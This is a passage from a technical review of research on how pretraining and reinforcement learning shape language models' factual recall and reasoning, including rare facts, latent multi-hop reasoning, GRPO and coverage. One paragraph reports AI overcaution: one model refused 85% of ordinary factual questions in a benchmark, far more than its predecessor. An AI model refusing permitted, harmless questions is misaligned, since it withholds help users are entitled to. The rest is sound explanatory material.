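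This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rise with size is guaranteed. The tiers are defined by which sizes of model succeed, and the filter removes questions that smaller models get right and larger ones get wrong. However, the other models broadly followed the same pattern, which the tiers and filter didn't guarantee.

Li's comparison over time depends less on the sorting. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones showed no more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. But scores at a fixed size on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Better training seems to have improved problem-solving a lot without letting models of a given size store more obscure facts.

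One explanation is that a fact like a founding year can't be worked out and has to be stored. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose estimate both studies cite, put a network's capacity at roughly 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and Morris and colleagues later put it at about 3.6. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a network with a billion weights could hold about 220 million such years if it stored nothing else, not even the museums' names. A network with ten times as many weights could hold ten times as many facts, but only ones that the text repeats often enough.

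Some facts about famous subjects are rare. Li grouped Wikidata subjects by the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered them. Among the most widely covered, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. People often mention a famous bridge but rarely say when it opened. Counting how often a subject appears would therefore miss long-tail facts about well-known subjects.

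Li's results also cover the strongest models up to about June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored about 83% overall, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 81%. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions, while the older GPT-5 answered 44%. On tier 7 the best models reached only 22–28%, and some of that came from lucky guesses and a few questions that were too easy. The strongest models are getting better at obscure facts, but the companies don't publish these models' sizes, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the improvement comes from scale.

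Low scores can also come from refusals, which Li counts as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and scored much higher overall. Later training can therefore hide facts that a model learned in pretraining, and part of an apparent gap in knowledge may be a reluctance to guess.

### Facts with few mentions, or only one

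Frequent facts dominate the average loss, so a model can lose rare ones without its developer noticing. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) showed this for low-precision training, which saves computation by rounding the numbers in a network's multiplications to very few bits. They trained small networks on biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared 1 to 256 times, and compared ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with a simulated 4-bit format.

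The 4-bit networks needed 1.32 times as many mentions to recall the same share of facts, although their loss was only 0.5% higher. With the biographies mixed into ordinary web text, they needed 1.52 times as many, and the loss was about 2% higher. Some of the shortfall came from rounding during the test. When Lu and Zhang tested both networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

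The loss barely moved because it is an average, and half of the tokens that stated a fact in the biographies-only data belonged to people who appeared 256 times. Both networks had learned those facts. By the end of training, the 4-bit networks' recall was 11–12 percentage points lower for people who appeared two to four times and almost unchanged for those who appeared at least 32 times. These networks had at most about 100 million weights, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. In the web-text experiment, even the 16-bit networks rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer.

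Facts that appear only once in the training data limit a model in a different way. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements in a training set appear exactly once. The next statement from the same source then has about a 20% chance of being new, according to a standard statistical estimate. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often such statements occur, should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. If it can't tell which of those are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

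The theorem puts a floor under the rate of false statements:

$$\text{rate of false statements}\ \ge\ \hat\mu-\text{calibration error}-\text{small terms}$$

where μ̂ is the share of statements seen once. The number of weights doesn't appear in it, so a bigger network would still have to make things up at this rate if it stayed calibrated and the text stayed the same. This applies only to arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out. A model can get a new sum right by following the rules of arithmetic.

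Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that science lies in between, because some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They trained two open models to propose materials with given properties, and varied how many training examples used a combination of chemical elements found in no other example. With more of these one-off combinations, both models found more real materials that were missing from their training data. When the researchers tested one model on materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, its wrong proposals also increased with more one-off combinations. So an example seen once can help a model produce something new. But this was further training on a narrow task, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could recall the one-off examples.

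### What survives of the second proposition

Scaling improves recall of rare facts as well as common ones. Recall of rare facts improved with model size even in the study best known for its pessimistic conclusions, and larger models correctly recall less-cited papers than smaller models do. Once a model knows most of the common facts, it has room to improve mainly on the rare ones.

At any given size, a model is still generally more likely to know a common fact than a rare one, and steady progress on rare facts has required multiplying the number of weights. As models grow, the gap can widen before it narrows, so the direction of change depends on which sizes are compared. The gap remains large for facts that the training text mentions only a few times, and a good average loss or a high score on familiar questions can hide it.

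## How much multi-step reasoning does pretraining teach?

A model may have learned that Dante was born in Florence and that the Arno flows through Florence, but still fail to name the river that flows through Dante's birthplace. It has to store the two facts, but it could work out the answer from them. According to the third proposition, pretraining develops this ability only weakly. The older evidence comes from models that did a task well with familiar material and badly with unfamiliar material.

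### Accuracy that follows the training text

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested three models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. The Pile is public, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in it. They asked the models to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Given two solved examples, the largest model, GPT-J, got 36% of the products right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the rarest tenth. On addition, GPT-J got 88% of the sums right, and the gap was 17 points.

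GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication problems differed by more than 20 points between those with 23 and those with 24. A model that had properly learned multiplication should do about equally well on both. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the pretraining data, so the model had plenty of chances to learn what they mean.

However, common numbers also tend to be small or round, like 10 and 20, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues measured a correlation, so part of their 78-point gap may be due to difficulty. The gap nearly disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

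GPT-4 was much better at arithmetic, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the text was. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shift cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

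GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, which is common online. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

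GPT-4 must have learned something about the cipher, because it got 13% of the improbable word strings right, and guessing would almost never produce one. It probably carried out the procedure unreliably and filled the gaps with whatever usually comes next.

The effect was weaker after reinforcement learning but still present. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But it handled rare versions of tasks much better than earlier models did. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. Task frequency mattered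 again on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter.

### A shortcut in place of a plan

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that next-token training could fail to teach planning because, on some tasks, it never produces a good next-token predictor. They distinguish this from the familiar complaint that small errors add up as a model writes. For example, a model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. That complaint assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well and makes mistakes only when it generates text.

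Their example is a path-finding task. Several separate paths lead away from a central node, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose one path runs 17 → 4 → 9 → 22 and another runs 17 → 8 → 30 → 5. The prompt lists the six connections in random order and asks for the route from 17 to 5. The easy way to solve this is to start at 5 and trace back through 30 to 8, which shows that the first step from 17 is to 8.

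During next-token training, the model sees the correct earlier part of the answer whenever it predicts a token, which is called teacher forcing. This changes what it has to learn:

1. To predict 30, the model sees "17, 8" and only needs to find the connection that starts at 8. It can find 5 in the same way, by looking up 30. Neither prediction requires a plan.
2. To predict 8, the model sees only 17, which has two connections leading out of it. This is the only token that requires tracing the route back from the goal.
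3. The lookup is easy, so the network learns it early. The loss on the later tokens then falls almost to zero, and they no longer push the network towards planning.
4. The network now has to learn to plan from the first turn alone. If it guesses between two paths, its loss there is log 2, or about 0.7, and its loss everywhere else is close to zero.

This last step is very hard to learn. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the right first turn is at least as hard as learning a parity function. Just as knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help in guessing a parity, tracing the route most of the way back doesn't help the network guess the first turn, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

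*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found that, on new graphs of the same kind, the trained model picked a path at random and then followed it. Such a model is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the failure in Transformers, the standard design for language models, and in Mamba, a different design. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), they also showed that a lack of training data wasn't the cause.

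The networks can represent the solution. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes the failure to too much supervision, since nearly all of the training signal goes into learning the shortcut. If the training answers give the route backwards, starting from the goal, every step becomes a simple lookup and the failure disappears. The order of steps in a text can therefore determine whether a model learns to solve the problem. This could matter for ordinary text too, because a published proof often opens with the right construction and leaves out the search that led to it.

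This is far from showing that pretraining on web text fails to teach planning. In an FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan says the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, whereas language does branch. He expects a model to solve the task if its training includes graphs of varying complexity, and he agrees that chain of thought or reinforcement learning could help. He is also concerned that even a model that eventually recovers from such shortcuts may have wasted data and computation on them.

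### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective by gradient descent tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. If they are right, pretraining could teach a model many partial versions of addition or deduction, each tied to particular contexts, and the model would do worst where its training text was sparse.

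Their main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same skull, one bred by people and one trained to copy the picture. They found the same contrast with two other bred pictures. They also checked whether the trained network's features looked disorganised only because of the axes used to view them, but changing the axes didn't reveal a hidden order. When they varied the weights in random directions, the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the copy still distorted without a meaningful pattern.

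They suggest that the order of learning explains the difference. The breeders' pictures became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start. Pretraining text has a similar problem because it mixes arithmetic and calculus from the start. If a network has to do sums in calculus problems before it can add reliably, it may develop a separate trick for calculus. The parity experiments of Minniti and colleagues fit this idea, since networks learned a shortcut for a composite task when that task was much more common than its component.

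The extension to language models is a conjecture. Besides the example of GPT-3 and chickens, Kumar and colleagues cite research on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network encoded the state of the board but updated it with many very specific rules instead of the general rules of the game. They also asked GPT-4o to replace every other item in a sequence. It succeeded in all three trials with numbers and failed in all three with words. But the words formed a sentence, and GPT-4o kept changing "am" to "are" after it had replaced "I". The preference for likely text that McCoy and colleagues found could explain this without two separate mechanisms for replacing items.

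The copying network also differs from a language model in that it was trained on every possible input, so it gained nothing from learning a rule that would work on new ones. A language model constantly has to process new sentences, so it does gain from learning reusable procedures such as column addition. Kumar and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether a network trained on trillions of skulls would eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical.

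### Evidence that pretraining teaches procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the outputs of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The most influential documents often contained the answer to factual questions but rarely to simple mathematics problems, which suggests that the models had not just memorised the answers to those problems. Many of the documents that influenced the mathematics answers showed how to solve that type of problem, for example by giving a formula or code for finding the slope of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers.

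This is good evidence that pretraining teaches reusable procedures, but the problems were simple and the documents were a small sample of the pretraining data. The models also wrote out their steps, so the study provides little evidence about latent reasoning.

Networks can also learn a general rule long after memorising their examples. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the rest of the table. After much more training, they got nearly all of the rest right too. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Kumar and colleagues mention it as one way a fractured representation might become unified.

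In 2024, Wang and colleagues found something similar with two-step questions about invented facts. After very long training, their networks could answer new two-step questions, but only about facts that had appeared in other two-step examples. Grokking usually requires far more repetition of the same examples than a language model gets in pretraining, so these experiments show that next-token training can produce these abilities, but not that it usually does.

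Even the path-finding task has a version that networks can learn. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* also describes experiments in which the network stored a single fixed graph in its weights during training instead of reading it in the prompt. The network could then find the correct first turn for goals whose routes it hadn't seen. It seems to have arranged the nodes in its representations so that it could replace a search over many connections with a much simpler comparison. Latent reasoning may therefore not involve working step by step.

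### How many steps can a model take without writing?

To measure latent reasoning, researchers ask a question that combines two facts and make the model answer immediately. However, the training text may have already combined those facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without working out the year, 1984, because the actress and the country often appear together. The researchers therefore excluded questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

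When the intermediate answer was a country, the best models could still combine the facts they knew in about 80% of cases. When it was a year, this fell to about 5%. So latent two-step reasoning exists, but its success depends heavily on the type of intermediate answer.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorised answers by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models did well at combining two invented facts when they could write out the intermediate step, but failed when they couldn't. Even without writing it out, they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining.

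A Transformer may fail a two-step question even when it knows both facts, because it processes each token through a fixed series of layers. It has to find the intermediate answer in an earlier layer and then use it to look up the second fact in a later one. If it has stored the second fact only in the early layers, it finds the intermediate answer too late to look that fact up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models found the correct intermediate answer but often didn't use it in their higher layers. Writing the intermediate answer down solves this problem because the model then processes it as input, starting from the first layer.

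Correct answers don't always come from such an orderly sequence, either. For questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain could be read off the activations. At the last token of four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at around layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate answer at around layer 19. If the model were working through the steps in order at that token, the intermediate answer should have become readable first. The model may have used associations between the question and the answer, or done some of the work at other tokens.

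Except for GPT-J, the models in these tests may have had further training after pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested 64 pretrained models before any SFT or reinforcement learning. They had between 1.3 billion and 8 billion weights and had trained on 1–2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. All the information the model needed was stated in the prompt, which gave the birth years of three people and matched each of three others to one of them born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

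Nearly all of the models scored within five points of guessing. Only the Transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%. A model would get this score if it followed the link on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest:

$$0.25 + 0.75\times\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$$

Even this advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. Changing the wording or using other attributes, such as cities, didn't help. The same models were almost perfect when the text stated the person's birth year directly, so they could read the facts but not combine them.

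The strongest current models can do more. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published tests that chained together well-known facts, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of the two-step questions and a third of the three-step ones correctly, while GPT-4 got about 10% of the two-step questions right. All the models were near chance at four steps. Gemini 3 Pro had also gone through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results whether the improvement came from that or from larger and better pretraining.

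### Reasoning and recall as models grow

In a rough comparison based on Allen-Zhu's results, knowledge improved more with size than two-step reasoning did. Between 1.3 billion and 8 billion weights, the standard Transformer's score on MMLU, a broad exam that relies heavily on knowledge, rose from 44.5% to 60.6%, while its two-step score only just started to rise above guessing. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed how poorly the models did at two-step reasoning.

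Networks may not always learn facts more easily than rules. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Barron and White in which small networks favoured rules. Larger networks in that work used their extra capacity to store facts, sometimes at the expense of applying the rules to new cases. The content of the training data also seems to matter a lot. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu gave small networks multi-step lookup problems throughout training. A Transformer with fewer than 100 million weights, modified to mix information between neighbouring tokens, soon solved new problems almost perfectly.

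Those networks also learned by next-token prediction, so the objective can teach latent multi-step reasoning to a network less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that struggled with birth years. Ordinary web text may contain too few passages that a model can predict only by combining two earlier statements. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, while the model is acquiring most of its knowledge.

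### Weak in the activations, unreliable on the page

The third proposition is mostly right about latent reasoning. Base models with up to 8 billion weights barely manage two steps, even when the prompt supplies all the facts. Larger models manage two and sometimes three, but their success depends on the kind of fact, and it's unclear how much of that success comes from pretraining.

The proposition is much less accurate about written reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model behind R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the competition problems it was tested on at the first try, and base models solve many more hard problems when they get repeated attempts. Researchers have also found features related to reasoning inside base models. A model with a lot of ability can still score low on the first try, because errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each of ten steps right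 90% of the time and can't correct itself, it will finish correctly only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish correctly 82% of the time without learning any new kind of step.

That calculation assumes the model already has all the steps it needs. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments in which a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions did not learn to correct its own mistakes. Fine-tuning could add this skill only if it lasted about as long as pretraining. Pretraining can therefore leave some skills unreliable and others missing, and a low benchmark score doesn't distinguish between the two.

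## Why could rewarding correct answers teach what next-token prediction does not?

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of five. More next-token training on the same kind of text won't necessarily raise that rate. The loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of answer as often as it appears in the text, so if most writers guess or leave out the working, a well-trained model will usually do the same. Rewarding correct answers can make the model use a good method more often, even if that method is rare in the text.

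### One update of GRPO

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO avoids that expense by sampling a group of answers to the same question and comparing them with each other. An answer with reward r_i gets an *advantage* of

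$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose the model samples eight answers to the farm sum and two of them reach the correct result, 9. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

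GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a correct answer starts with a probability of 0.30, GRPO gives no further credit for raising that probability above 0.36. The model then samples new answers, and the process repeats.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage when the reward depends only on the result, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. If an answer correctly adds 3 and 2 to get 5 and then adds 5 and 4 to get 10, the update discourages the correct first step as much as the mistake. GRPO can separate them only by comparing many answers. Suppose both correct answers and three of the wrong ones contain "3 and 2 make 5", while the other three wrong ones contain "3 and 2 make 6". Adding up the advantages gives a rough idea of the push on each step:

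- "3 and 2 make 5" gets 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73.
- "3 and 2 make 6" gets −3 × 0.58, or about −1.73.
- "Let's count", which appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, gets about zero.

Useful steps become more likely during training because they appear more often in correct answers, even though nobody has labeled them as useful. The method is noisy, and it also strengthens bad steps that happen to appear in correct answers.

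### When every answer fails

The size of the advantages depends on how many of the eight answers are correct:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt at a question succeeds, it gets a large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the algorithm, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

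If all eight answers fail, the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. Every advantage is then zero, even if some answers were nearly correct.

This makes very hard questions almost useless for training. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Sampling 16 answers, as DeepSeek-AI did, raises it to 1.6%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's training went through its questions only about 1.6 times. A question with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing a rewarded answer during training,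 if its success rate had stayed the same. The rate may rise, however, because what the model learns from easier questions can make harder ones solvable.

### A common short answer and a rare long one

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where next-token training teaches a model a perfect method that it seldom uses. The task was to find the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Most training sequences gave the bits followed by just the result. The rest gave the bits followed by a running parity, updated after each bit. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, the short form is "1" and the long form is "1 1 0 1 1".

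Each step in the long form combines the previous result with one more bit, an operation that a network learns quickly. The short form requires the network to combine all the bits at once, with no reward for partial progress, much as in the path-finding task.

After training on 12.8 million sequences, a quarter of them long, the model wrote the long form in 25% of its sampled answers and got those right. It guessed in the other 75% and was right half the time, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

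The model did even worse with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Every long answer begins by repeating the first bit, and half of the short guesses happen to match it, so that bit has a probability of 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 of being the first token of the answer. After writing it, the model continues with the long form with probability 0.25/0.625, or 40%, and stops with probability 60%, so greedy decoding stops. The final answer is then a copy of the first bit, which is right half the time.

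Greedy decoding produces the long form only if that form makes up more than a third of the training data, both in this calculation and in the experiments with Transformers. Below that threshold, a developer who tested the model with greedy decoding would conclude that it couldn't compute parity, although it did so correctly in a quarter of its samples.

Adding a reward changes the proportions. The simplest of the algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tried, called STaR, samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. Suppose 10 of 100 sampled answers are long and all of those are right, while 45 of the 90 short ones are right by luck. The filter keeps 55 answers, of which 10, or 18%, are long. If p is the share of long answers before a round, the share afterwards is

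$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so the share of long answers rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47%. It passes the one-third threshold in the third round, and greedy decoding then gets every answer right.

GRPO produced the same change in the experiments. When long sequences made up 25% of the pretraining data, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little further training, and the answers grew from one token to 50. Long answers became more common because they were more often correct, even though the reward didn't favour length.

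R1-Zero's answers also became longer during training, which Guo and colleagues describe as the model learning to use more thinking time. A common explanation is that hard problems need more computation than a network can do before writing its first token. This doesn't fully explain parity, because even a shallow Transformer can represent the function that gives the answer directly, but doesn't learn it from a feasible number of examples. Both the limit on computation and the difficulty of learning could apply to R1-Zero.

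### How rare can the long answers be?

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified model built from linear predictors. Next-token training followed by STaR learns the parity of d bits in a number of training steps polynomial in d, as long as the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small in d. A share of 1/d² is enough, but the theorem does not cover a share of 1/2^d. For 50 bits, these shares are one sequence in 2,500 and about one in 10^15. The reward in the proof is stricter than in most outcome RL because it checks every step of a long answer.

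The odds start at one in 2,500 and need to double 11 times to pass the threshold, so reinforcement learning doesn't take many rounds even when good demonstrations are rare. Pretraining is the more demanding stage, because it has to include enough long examples for the model to learn from them. When only 5% of the sequences were long, reinforcement learning didn't work reliably after 20,000 pretraining steps, but it succeeded more often after 50,000.

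The same dependence appeared in multiplication. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on products of five-digit numbers, with the full working shown in a quarter of the examples. Greedy accuracy stayed close to zero during next-token training, then rose rapidly towards 100% with GRPO. Guesses at such a product are almost never right, so nearly every rewarded answer must have contained the working. But when the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples showed the working, the network never learned to multiply that way from next-token training, and reinforcement learning couldn't make up for that.

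The tests on Llama models are closer to ordinary practice. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and left out the reasoning in 95% of the examples. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning. Training with GRPO then quickly raised accuracy to that model's level and beyond. By then the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers suggest that the model was drawing on its pretraining.

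The reward in this test also gave points for the required format, so rewarding correctness may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers ran similar tests with instruction-tuned Llama models on MATH, a harder set of problems, but they believe those models had already been trained heavily on MATH before release.

These experiments show that an ability can seem to appear during reinforcement learning when next-token training had already taught it, but they don't show that this always happens. In the parity and multiplication tasks, the researchers put complete, correct solutions in the training data and then rewarded the model on the same task. Internet text, by contrast, contains mistakes and missing steps, and a developer may want the model to solve problems for which the text has no full solution.

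### Coverage

Theorists define a model's *coverage* as the probability it assigns to correct solutions before reinforcement learning (RL). If a model writes a correct solution once in C attempts, the number of answers it has to sample for standard outcome RL grows in proportion to C. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts therefore has to sample about 100 times as many answers as one that succeeds once in 10.

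Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a more detailed measure:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here π is a source of good answers y to a question x, and π̂ is the model. The result is the share of the source's answers that are at least N times less probable under the model, so a lower share means better coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N, where the model writes N answers and a check picks the best, succeeds if and only if this share is low. For reinforcement learning such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

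They also show why the average loss can be a poor guide to coverage. If one answer in 1,000 takes an unusual form and a small training set happens to contain none of these, a model might give that form a probability of zero. Its expected loss would then be infinite, even though it still covers the other 999 answers. In one of their experiments, on finding paths through graphs, the model's distribution kept getting closer to the data's while its coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who always picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore miss a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

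According to their main theorem, next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even when the loss over a whole answer is high, partly because the logarithmic loss heavily penalises a model for assigning very low probability to something that occurs in the text. However, the text has to include good answers reasonably often. On this theory, pretraining makes correct answers possible, and reinforcement learning depends on its having done so. Experiments with known training data are needed to determine how much exposure to good answers is enough in practice.

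### Building long solutions from short problems

Coverage falls quickly as problems get longer. If a model gets each of 20 stages right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would then almost never produce a useful signal.

A developer can reduce the number of samples needed by choosing the training problems carefully. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that chooses practice problems based on the model's own results. Ordinary training to an error rate of ε takes a number of samples proportional to C/ε. With the adaptive method, the number is closer to 1/ε + C. If C is 1,000 and the target error is 1%, this reduces the number of samples from 100,000 to 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The adaptive method still requires the model to solve full-length problems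 once in C attempts.

The sequel, from June 2026, removes that requirement for one class of problems. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, consider computations that apply the same rule at every step, where the current state contains everything needed for the next one. Adding numbers on a clock face is an example. Their algorithm works roughly like this:

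1. It divides a long problem into short blocks that the model can sometimes solve.
2. The model guesses the state at the end of the first block until the check accepts a guess. That state becomes the start of the next block.
3. The model trains on the blocks with outcome RL. The algorithm trains several versions, concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote.
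4. It chains the improved block solver together to solve the whole problem.

Guessing one block at a time makes the attempts needed for each block add up instead of multiplying. With 20 blocks and a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, the second step takes about 40 attempts on average, compared with about a million for guessing the whole solution at once. The training in the third step is necessary because errors accumulate along the chain. To keep the total error below 25% over 20 blocks, the solver can fail on at most 1.25% of them.

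In theory, then, a model can learn to solve problems that it had practically no chance of solving before. This makes it harder to argue that outcome RL can never go beyond the base model, since the long solutions are new even though the short steps are not. But the algorithm needs a way to check intermediate states, and a competition problem usually comes with only its final answer. Rajaraman and colleagues also assume that the computation is deterministic and that what comes next depends only on the current state, but natural language rarely divides so neatly into blocks.

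### How much can a model learn from one pass or fail?

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning (RL), philosopher Toby Ord compares the information in a token of text, about 3 bits, with that in a pass-or-fail result, at most one bit. The gap is wider early in pretraining, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. The model may also have to write 10,000 tokens to get a single result, and Ord guesses that a million is more realistic for long tasks such as software projects. He estimates that switching to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

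Even one bit is the best case, since it requires a success rate of 50%. If the success rate is p, the average information in a result is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.81 bits at 25% and about 0.01 bits at 1 in 1,000. Questions that the model nearly always fails are therefore poor training material by this measure too.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. By this argument, checking those answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, leaving aside the reward for format. At 3 bits per token, a model could get that much from about 1.8 million tokens of text, the length of about a dozen novels. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME competition rose by 62 percentage points.

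Ord raises several objections to his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than that. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit. He also accepts that some bits are worth much more than others.

The parity experiment supports the first objection. Its pretraining data included nearly 10 million short answers, each containing one bit that the model couldn't predict, yet the model learned nothing useful about parity from them. The rewards carried much less information in total, but they made the model favor the better of two familiar kinds of answer, and doubling the odds of that kind a few times was enough.

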